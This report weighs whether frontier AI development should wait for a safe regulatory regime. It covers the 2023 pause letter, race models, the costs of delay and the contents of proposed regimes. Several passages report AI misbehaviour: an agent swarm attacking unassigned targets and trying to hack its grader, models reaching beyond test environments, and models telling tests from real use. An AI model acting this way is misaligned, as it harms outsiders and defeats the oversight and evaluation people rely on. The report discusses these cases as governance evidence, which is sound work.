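# Whether AI development needs a safe regulatory regime first, and how one could be built

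## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Since 2023 a number of researchers and campaigners have argued that these frontier developers should stop, or at least go no further, until rules and institutions exist under which the work can proceed safely. A safe regulatory regime means those rules and institutions, along with the powers behind them. The main question is whether such a regime has to come first. More practical questions follow: what the regime would contain, whether governments could build it while development stood still, and which of the proposed designs would work. People who agree that a regime is badly needed can still disagree about whether developers should halt until it exists, since regulators may learn what to regulate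 only by watching the technology advance.

### Two meanings of "safe harbour"

The phrase "safe harbour" can describe what the regime-first camp wants, which is an environment where developers can carry on without endangering everyone else. Lawyers use the phrase more narrowly. *Instead of Asking AI Companies to ‘SLOW DOWN’* (2023), an investor's blog post, describes a safe harbour as a provision under which certain conduct does not break a rule if it meets specific conditions. For example, a law might shield a developer from some lawsuits if the developer had followed a published testing standard.

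The two meanings come from opposite ends of the debate. The blog post appeared in April 2023, two weeks after a famous call for a pause, and offered the legal device as an alternative to slowing down. Companies would be given guidelines, and those that followed them would be protected and could move faster. The protection does not always go to developers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposes protecting independent researchers who look for safety flaws in good faith, because AI companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate such flaws.

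From here on, this report uses "safe regulatory regime" for the broad meaning and "legal safe harbour" for the narrow one. A regime might well include a legal safe harbour but could hardly consist of one alone, because somebody still has to write the standard, check who meets it and deal with developers who ignore it.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

AI developers first collect and filter a very large amount of text, images and other data. They then train the model in two stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training,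 developers refine the model. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant.

Developers test the model along the way, connect it to other software, use it inside the company, release it to customers or the public, and keep modifying it afterwards. These stages overlap a good deal, which matters for anyone writing a rule that applies "before release".

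Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. A hundred thousand of these chips would need just under twelve days at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice, because chips never run at full speed throughout.

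Compute appeals to regulators mostly because a hundred thousand chips are hard to hide. Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments, argued that compute is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms because officials can measure it and few companies supply the chips. Compute also tracked capability reasonably well at the time, but that link has since weakened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use. Developers also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one at a fraction of the cost. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it gives strong abilities to models that fall below a compute threshold.

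A regulator has something to act on at every stage:

- **Before training**, it can require a developer to report a large run or to seek permission for it. Where the developer may not train or release a model until a regulator, or a body the regulator recognises, agrees, the system is an approval regime.
- **During testing**, it can demand particular tests, outside audits, or a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
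- **During internal use**, it can insist on embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to models and staff close to that of an employee.
- **At release**, it can refuse consent or attach conditions, and afterwards it can require monitoring and incident reports.

None of these points is secure alone. Tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Control over internal use is even less secure, because outsiders know little about the models that companies run only for themselves. Release can be irreversible, because no order can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download.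 The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers respond to the same problem by combining safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. A regime would presumably have to combine its controls in the same way.

### The harms a regime would have to prevent

AI can do many kinds of damage, from fraud to job losses, but the argument for holding back frontier development rests mainly on a few kinds that could be very large. For a sense of scale, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, or causes at least $1 billion in damage, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

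Misuse is the most familiar of them. People can use a model to attack computer systems or to help make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biology is less direct. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. It is still unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials holds people back.

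Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The same experts judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities this would require. Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), was much more concerned in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's forecast, though it is based on behaviour that had already occurred.

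In runaway automated AI research, developers use AI models to do the research that produces better models, the better models speed up the research, and capability may grow faster than anyone can understand or check it. Amodei wrote that this had begun across the industry around the summer of 2026. In June, a few months before he wrote this, Anthropic warned that AI systems were speeding up their own development at a pace that might outstrip existing safety and governance frameworks, according to *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, a note to clients from the law firm Shumaker.

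This last harm bears most directly on whether regulation should come first. A legislature can tighten the rules after a cyberattack, but if AI research accelerates itself, legislators run out of time to write them. The acceleration also happens largely during internal use, so regulators who examined models only on release could miss it altogether.

These risks depend partly on choices a regulator could influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) links misuse to the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He links loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

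### The open letter of March 2023

The demand for rules first became a public controversy on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit think tank, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. A pause here means a voluntary or government-ordered halt to training or improving models above some threshold, until a set date or until a condition is met. Under the letter's proposal, work on existing systems could continue. The pause would be public and verifiable and cover all key actors, and governments would impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter.

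The request rested on the principle that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The letter therefore proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers and policymakers would meanwhile work faster to build governance systems, and the letter listed the minimum these should include. Three weeks later, *Policymaking in the Pause* turned most of that list into recommendations to governments.

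| Item in the March letter | Recommendation in the April brief |
|---|---|
| New and capable regulatory authorities for AI | National agencies that set thresholds, require impact assessments and enforce the results |
| Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute | Access to large amounts of compute only after a comprehensive risk assessment |
| Provenance and watermarking, to tell real content from synthetic and to track leaked models | Separate measures on model leaks and on AI-generated content |
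| Auditing and certification | Mandatory certification by accredited outside auditors before high-risk systems go into use |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | Strict liability (no proof of fault needed) for developers of general-purpose systems |
| Public funding for technical safety research | More of this funding |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | None |

Six months was too short for such a serious list. Within days, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and said it hoped the pause would channel political will towards that work. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", though the institute later suggested a threshold of training compute. Nor did it explain how anyone would verify a pause, as Fortune (2023)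 noted. Verification, which means one party checking that another is keeping to agreed limits, has been a problem for every later proposal too.

The April brief subtly changed the request. It described a pause lasting until labs have protocols that make their systems safe, rather than for a fixed time. *Pause For Thought*, a blog post that reviewed a debate among people worried about AI risk later in 2023, distinguishes the two kinds of pause. A "simple pause" lasts for a fixed time, such as six months. The post found nobody in the debate willing to defend it, although many of the participants had signed the letter. A "regulatory pause", the kind at issue here, lasts until the social and political preparations are complete, for instance until a monitoring agency exists.

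No developer paused. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". After a year, Aguirre (2024) judged in the institute's own retrospective, *The Pause Letter*, that the companies had, if anything, sped up. The letter seemed to shift opinion, however. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, but in the same article the investor Reid Hoffman complained that its organisers had lost credibility with the developers they needed.

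Governments also took some steps toward regulation after the letter. By March 2024, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. It is unclear how much of this the letter caused. But governments started writing rules while development continued, which is weak evidence against the idea that they need a halt to begin. Aguirre replied that the most powerful systems remained largely ungoverned and that the technology had advanced faster than the rules.

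Amodei has since dismissed the 2023 idea on other grounds. He thinks the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of getting a model to behave as its makers intend. This is a fair objection to the letter's technical half, but it hardly affects the governance half, since a legislature can set up an agency or a liability rule without a powerful model to experiment on. The institute went further in 2025, with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. By late 2026, however, much of the argument had moved from pausing to pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it. Amodei favoured pacing, while critics such as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, still wanted a pause first.

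## Deciding whether rules must come first

A government that is thinking of holding back frontier development has three courses to compare. Developers could carry on under today's rules, carry on while officials write better ones, or wait until the better ones are in force. Few people in this debate defend today's rules. Manheim (2023), in *What’s in a Pause?*, noted that most critics of a moratorium already agreed that nobody should build dangerous systems, and disagreed about where the line belongs. So the argument for rules first has to show that waiting achieves something that writing the rules alongside development would not. It has three premises:

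1. Some of the failures that frontier AI could cause are irreversible.
2. Cautious developers lose ground to careless ones, so voluntary care will not last.
3. A developer who wants to take a dangerous step should have to show that it is safe enough, and nobody else should have to prove it dangerous first.

If these are all true, binding rules have to be in force before any step that could go irreversibly wrong. This is a weaker conclusion than "stop now", which also requires believing that the very next step might go irreversibly wrong. Much of the disagreement is about that additional claim.

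### Failures that nobody can reverse

Some failures would almost certainly be permanent. Stolen model weights, for instance, are as hard to recall as published ones. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, written while he was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a stolen model can become more dangerous after the theft, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. A model that a developer correctly judges harmless today could therefore be dangerous a year later.

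Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development probably wouldn't stay stopped for very long, since people would hardly forget about something so useful.

But stopping also causes irreversible losses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if advanced AI had brought better medicine sooner. Some critics also fear that a pause might never end. To judge the asymmetry between stopping and continuing, someone therefore has to estimate the irreversible losses from each.

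Irreversibility also doesn't determine when AI development should stop. A person could agree with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that loss of control was not yet possible, accept that it would be permanent, and still see no reason to stop this year.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the worry about competition, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

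A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All n teams then settle on the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

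- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
- Its own AI becomes more dangerous, which matters only if it would have won anyway. That costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when further cuts would do them as much harm as good, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More rivals (n) and more enmity (e) raise the danger. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

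Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table applies these formulas with μ set to 2, which means the largest possible capability gap between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
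|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' strengths usually increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. But when enmity is low and teams differ little in skill, teams that know every team's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own strength and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and they seldom beat many rivals.

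If a regime's embedded evaluators published exactly what each developer's models could do, they might intensify the race between developers unless the regime also set a minimum level of safety. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other, and therefore to reach agreements.

The model is a good argument for binding rules. Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and an authority forces all n teams to adopt total safety. Each team would still win with probability 1/n, and none would cause a disaster. Every team would be better off, yet none would adopt total safety first. The authority would have to bind every team with a real chance of winning. It would also have to act before any team wins, though that could still be well after the race has started.

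How much of this applies to real companies is debatable. In the model, there is one race with one winner, taking more care over safety always slows a team down, and nobody learns from near misses. All teams are equally hostile to one another, and there are no customers, courts or governments. Real frontier developers release one AI system after another and can lose business over a bad one.

Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but he also describes an opposing "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party.

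A single company may also be able to act cautiously without simply losing to its rivals. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's argument against such pauses, Irving (2026) imagines a frontier developer that stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow, which limits its potential loss. Irving doubts, though, that companies would find it any easier to agree in advance to stop if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. This seems like a reason to have a public authority judge that evidence instead. Competition therefore still puts a cautious company at a disadvantage, though perhaps not a ruinous one, and a rule that binds everyone reduces that disadvantage.

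### Who has to prove what

Drug makers have to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Most other industries face no such test, and opponents of a pause treat this as the norm. They argue that governments do not halt most new technologies, so anyone who wants to halt AI development should show that the benefits of doing so clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Good evidence tends to arrive late when a harm is new or becomes visible only once it is severe, and late evidence doesn't help if the harm is irreversible.

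I would not put the burden of proof wholly on either side, and neither does Manheim, who writes that any decision has to be justified, including a decision to move slowly on regulation.

 

A burden of proof also needs a standard. The standard in the 2023 open letter was safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", but tests still predict a model's behaviour in use rather poorly. If no available test can show that a model meets the standard, putting the burden on developers amounts to a ban. Bostrom thinks that allowing advanced AI only once it meets safety standards may be better in theory than banning it outright, but that regulators would struggle to write sensible criteria that are precise enough. So the premise is reasonable, but it has little effect until somebody has written the standard, which is a large part of building the regime.

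### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Both sides of the debate over whether rules must come first can cite the incident. California already had a frontier AI law, but that law requires transparency and does not make developers get permission before they run such agents.

People who want rules first see the incident as about as clear a warning as anyone is likely to get, because the agents slipped out of control when they had the chance and more capable agents will have more chances. A powerful system can do great harm while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless, so the agents' lack of malicious intent, which left some sceptics unimpressed, is a poor reason for comfort. Amodei took the incident very seriously but still concluded that the industry should slow down rather than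 stop.

The incident is decent evidence that a leading developer cannot yet foresee what its agents will do, and that outsiders may bear the consequences. It is weaker evidence for delaying development until rules are in place, because the damage was small and people learned from it, which is how opponents of a pause expect safety to improve. A regulatory regime would have helped only if it had covered experiments as well as releases and its inspectors had spotted the danger in time.

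### Learning from the models that exist

Opponents of a pause say that safety research needs powerful models to work on. Nora Belrose made this case in the 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* reviewed. She argued that alignment research done before such models existed was mostly armchair theory and left dead ends that still confuse the field. Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that the early theorists got some things right and even roughly described the direction later research took.

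Karnofsky answered instead that the models of 2023 could already teach researchers a huge amount. Amodei disagrees, but the objection has surely weakened since 2023. Researchers now have much stronger models to study, and a halt to new training would not take those away.

The timing of the halt may still matter. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" just after a developer builds a truly advanced system and before it deploys the system widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He therefore favours a short pause late in development. However, people may fail to recognise the right moment. The essay *AI pause the case for ASAP* also questions whether advocates have a limited stock of "pausing credit" to save for later.

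A commenter under Belrose's essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, complained that she had attacked a straw man. The commenter wanted a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible, which Belrose supported. The reply was that this looked the same as a temporary pause. But the commenter was describing a regulatory pause rather than a simple one, and its value depends on how likely somebody is to build the regulatory institutions.

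### Rules written too early, and rules that fail

Officials who regulate a technology before they understand it may regulate the wrong thing. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. A push for a pause could produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms without reducing the real risks. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. And if a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might reject a later one that was needed.

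Manheim has a good reply to the worry that governments know too little about AI to regulate it. He agrees that technology would quickly outpace a fixed policy, so he wants governments to create a body that can make and revise decisions. Legislators could give this body the job of identifying dangerous models, and define its powers, without knowing today which models those are.

A broader objection is that this kind of regulation rarely works, because knowledge spreads, hardware gets cheaper, and more organisations can build or rent powerful AI. In the 2023 debate, Manheim cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning as counterexamples.

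Scott Alexander argues in *Pause For Thought* that regulation fails in a predictable way, usually stopping many good things along with the bad. His main example is American nuclear power, where he says there has been no major accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975. This overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although that accident released little radiation. If he is broadly right, over-caution is worth accepting for someone who fears extinction but far too harmful for someone who mainly fears spam. Such caution would not help against an AI that could deceive the regulator or one that was already dangerous in testing.

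### Rivals and lost benefits

In November 2026, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His company would lose a great deal from a pause, but the point about rivals does not depend on his motives. Manheim, who wants far more regulation, also thinks a halt by one company or country would favour the least responsible actors.

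The usual reply is that this counts against a pause by one country and in favour of an agreement among several. Amodei himself wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he wants legislation that sets speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. These positions put him closer to the rules-first camp than his remarks about pausing suggest. He agrees that the current pace is too fast for safety, but not that development has to stop while the problem is fixed.

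### Two positions in between

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI soon without changing course. His ideal pause would cover larger models, the most useful hardware and important new algorithms. It would end when developers could see how to advance a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and another pause might follow soon after. He thought this process could take decades.

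He was much less sure about the pauses that governments might actually adopt. He guessed, without confidence, that a moratorium the US legislature passed with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would signal how serious the threat was. He also guessed, also without confidence, that a pause by executive order would be bad, given patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it.

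In practice, Karnofsky backed responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop if its models reach a dangerous level of capability before its protections are ready. People who think the danger is remote can also agree to this, because they don't expect to have to stop. Karnofsky thought regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own promises. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

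Manheim could not support any of the concrete pauses proposed in 2023, because they had no clear criteria, no agreement from the companies and countries concerned, and no means of monitoring. He wanted countries to start monitoring large models and enforcing existing laws immediately. He also wanted them to pass a law that would, from 2025, ban the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. Development could continue until then, but everyone would know when the ban would take effect.

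The trigger is clever because the people who are slow to build the regulator would bear the consequences of delay. It is also risky, since the ban would take effect even if the regulator wasn't ready, and politicians could postpone the date.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) helps show what these two positions share. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, says safe development depends on three things: progress in safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. On this view, a government most urgently needs the ability to stop AI development, which it can acquire before deciding whether to use it.

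### What delay costs

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower progress is often not safer. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe, so total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.1% a year. The total risk is about 4.9% if the stage lasts 50 years, but about 2.5% if faster progress shortens it to 25.

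Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, the way pollution sometimes does when countries grow richer. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

This argument seriously challenges the assumption that standing still is safe, but it concerns technology as a whole. A pause on frontier AI would not restrict medicine, energy or most of computing. The paper also makes an exception for cases where the danger comes from each new experiment rather than from time spent at a given level of technology. In those cases, running the experiments sooner does not reduce the risk, but skipping the most dangerous ones does.

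The other exception, which is close to the rules-first argument, arises when policies and protective tools improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. In one example, risk at time t is the technology level multiplied by 1/(1 + t)². Total risk stays finite and humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than 1 + t, but if it grows faster, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. So it matters a great deal whether rule-making can speed up along with AI.

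Carl Shulman, who helped build the race model, raised a related objection to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner. The draft treated safety policy as a single collective choice for the whole world, but nobody makes that choice in a race.

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. If people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then launching it raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. At that risk, the 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly the 40 years people already have. This calculation assumes the only choice is to launch now or never. When he allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few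 years at most, and longer only if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is fairly slow. He summarizes the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's conclusion certainly depends heavily on its choice to count only living people. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cited an older result of Bostrom's that counts future generations too. On that view, a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish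 actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. This is a reason not to leave the timing to the people who run AI companies.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show what the decision depends on, though only the comparisons between them matter. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if development continues now, and would fall to 7% after a two-year wait that produced good rules. Suppose the wait also reduces the value at stake by 2%, through lost benefits and a weaker position relative to rivals.

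Going ahead is worth 0.90. Waiting is worth 0.93 × 0.98, or 0.911, so waiting is slightly better. If mediocre rules only bring the risk down to 9%, waiting is worth 0.892, which is worse than going ahead. The rules have to get the risk below about 8.2% to justify the wait.

The pause might also produce no rules at all. Risk would then stay at 10% and the two years would be lost, which leaves 0.882. Waiting is better only if the chance of getting the good rules is at least about 61%. If a pause that produced no rules also raised the risk to 12%, perhaps because development moved to places where developers are less careful, the chance would have to be at least about 77%.

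These thresholds depend heavily on the starting risk. In the next table, the loss from delay stays at 2%, and good rules are always assumed to remove three-tenths of the risk.

| Risk now | Go ahead | Wait and get good rules | Wait and get nothing | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.960 | Waiting never pays |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.882 | 61% |
| 30% | 0.700 | 0.774 | 0.686 | 16% |

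Two people who care equally about human life can reach opposite conclusions about a pause if they estimate the risk differently. Someone who puts the risk at 30% should accept a pause that will probably fail, while someone who puts it at 2% should reject one that is certain to succeed. After the 2023 debate, Manheim similarly came to think that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. According to *Pause For Thought*, Belrose convinced him of this.

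People's values affect the decision by changing how much they think would be lost by waiting. With a starting risk of 10% and good rules guaranteed, waiting is better if the loss from delay is less than about 3.2%. Bostrom's model gives people now alive a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so about 4.9% of them would die during a two-year wait, and he would go ahead. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 1.5% of the world's population over two years, because most people alive today will die much later. With that figure, waiting is better even on his narrow view of whose interests count. For someone who gives full weight to future generations, the loss from a two-year delay is close to zero, unless the delay lets a more dangerous rival win.

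A government that chose to wait should repeat the calculation during the wait. Halfway through, half the loss from delay has already happened, so finishing is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only about 30%. A pause that was a bad idea at the start can therefore be worth finishing. For the same reason, officials can nearly always find a respectable argument for a little more time, so they should agree at the start what progress they expect and by when. A year without a draft standard or an agency to enforce it would be a bad sign.

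It is fairer to compare waiting with going ahead while governments write the rules than with going ahead and gaining nothing in safety, as the comparisons above do. If going ahead this way reduced the risk from 10% to below about 8.9%, it would be better than the two-year wait, even if the wait produced better rules. So the case for rules first depends on how much worse, or how much too late, the rules would be if governments wrote them while the technology kept developing.

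## Listing what the regime must contain and what existing law supplies

We can't judge whether good rules would come too late without knowing what they would contain and how many of them governments have already written. Three published lists are a reasonable place to start because the organizations behind them want quite different things. The Future of Life Institute wrote its list in April 2023 to tell governments what to do during a pause. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a federal law that would bind OpenAI itself. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, published 23 recommendations in August 2026. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

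The lists overlap a good deal, and merging them gives about ten components. A simple test for each is to ask what would go wrong without it that the others would not catch.

### Ten components

A regulator has to know which models exist, what they can do and how much compute their makers use, or it will learn about a dangerous model no sooner than the public does. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to monitor data centres, and wanted chips to carry firmware that alerts regulators to unauthorised training runs. The Institute for Progress focuses more on what happens inside companies. It wants to know how much compute goes to experiments that AI models designed, how often humans review the work, and how much more capable a company's internal models are than the ones it sells. This focus is probably better now, since runaway automated research would happen largely during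 internal use.

Routine reports won't contain everything, so a regime also needs incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. An incident report lets other developers fix a flaw before it hurts them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models reached beyond test environments. Mascellino (2026) counted four cases at Anthropic by the end of September in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

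Employees may know about a danger long before it causes an incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees whose managers ignore a warning need someone outside the company to report it to and protection from losing their jobs for doing so.

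A safety standard sets how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a developer must produce. Without one, a tester can find that a model beats virologists at solving laboratory problems, but nobody can say whether the model has failed. A standard is also of little use without independent testing, because developers would decide for themselves whether their models met it.

A regulator that finds a danger must be able to block a release or stop a training run. Otherwise it can only publish a warning. Liability makes carelessness expensive even where the regulator never looked. The Future of Life Institute proposed a strong version, in which a victim could recover the full loss from either the developer or a company that used the system with the developer's permission. But liability is a poor substitute for the power to stop a release or training run, because it deters least where the harm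 is largest, since no company can pay out more than it owns.

The other rules depend on security for model weights, since none of them will restrain a thief who copies a model. Society also has to prepare for failures that no one catches, for instance by patching software faster and building better defences against engineered viruses. These preparations are useful even if the AI danger never arrives.

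A regulator needs money and staff to do all this work. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Department of Commerce that tests frontier models. The Institute for Progress, which earlier proposed a staff of 184 on a budget of $84 million a year, wants Congress to give CAISI at least that much. It also wants CAISI to place its own people inside the frontier companies.

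### Where the lists disagree

The three lists differ most over what happens after somebody finds a problem.

| Component | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 | Institute for Progress, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Accredited auditors certify high-risk systems before use | CAISI must test the most capable models before public release; outside auditors check compliance every year | CAISI organises outside evaluators; no compulsory test |
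| Power to block or stop | No certificate, no release; no large compute without a risk assessment | None; CAISI recommends and the developer decides | None; crossing a threshold prompts talks about moving resources |
| Liability | Strict liability for developers | Penalties for breaking the rules; no blanket legal safe harbour | Not on the list |
| Security of weights | Measures to prevent and track leaks | A legal duty | Agreed guidelines, tried out in a government facility |
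| Compute | Monitoring of data centres at home | Export controls and more American capacity | Export controls, plus technology to verify agreements |

OpenAI's list is stricter than one might expect from a company proposing rules for itself. It includes mandatory tests, a legal duty to protect unreleased weights, and periodic outside assessments that cover internal use. Publishing a bad test result would embarrass a developer, which may delay some releases. But a developer worried about a rival could publish the result and release the model anyway.

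The timing rule is a bigger weakness. Under OpenAI's proposal, if CAISI does not finish a test by the legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore make the testing requirement ineffective by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI does want CAISI properly funded, and would introduce compulsory testing only once CAISI has the capacity. Manheim's 2023 proposal had the opposite default, because his ban would take effect whether or not the regulator was ready. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so states could no longer fill gaps that Congress left.

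The blueprint was also a piece of lobbying. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it appeared the same week OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders.

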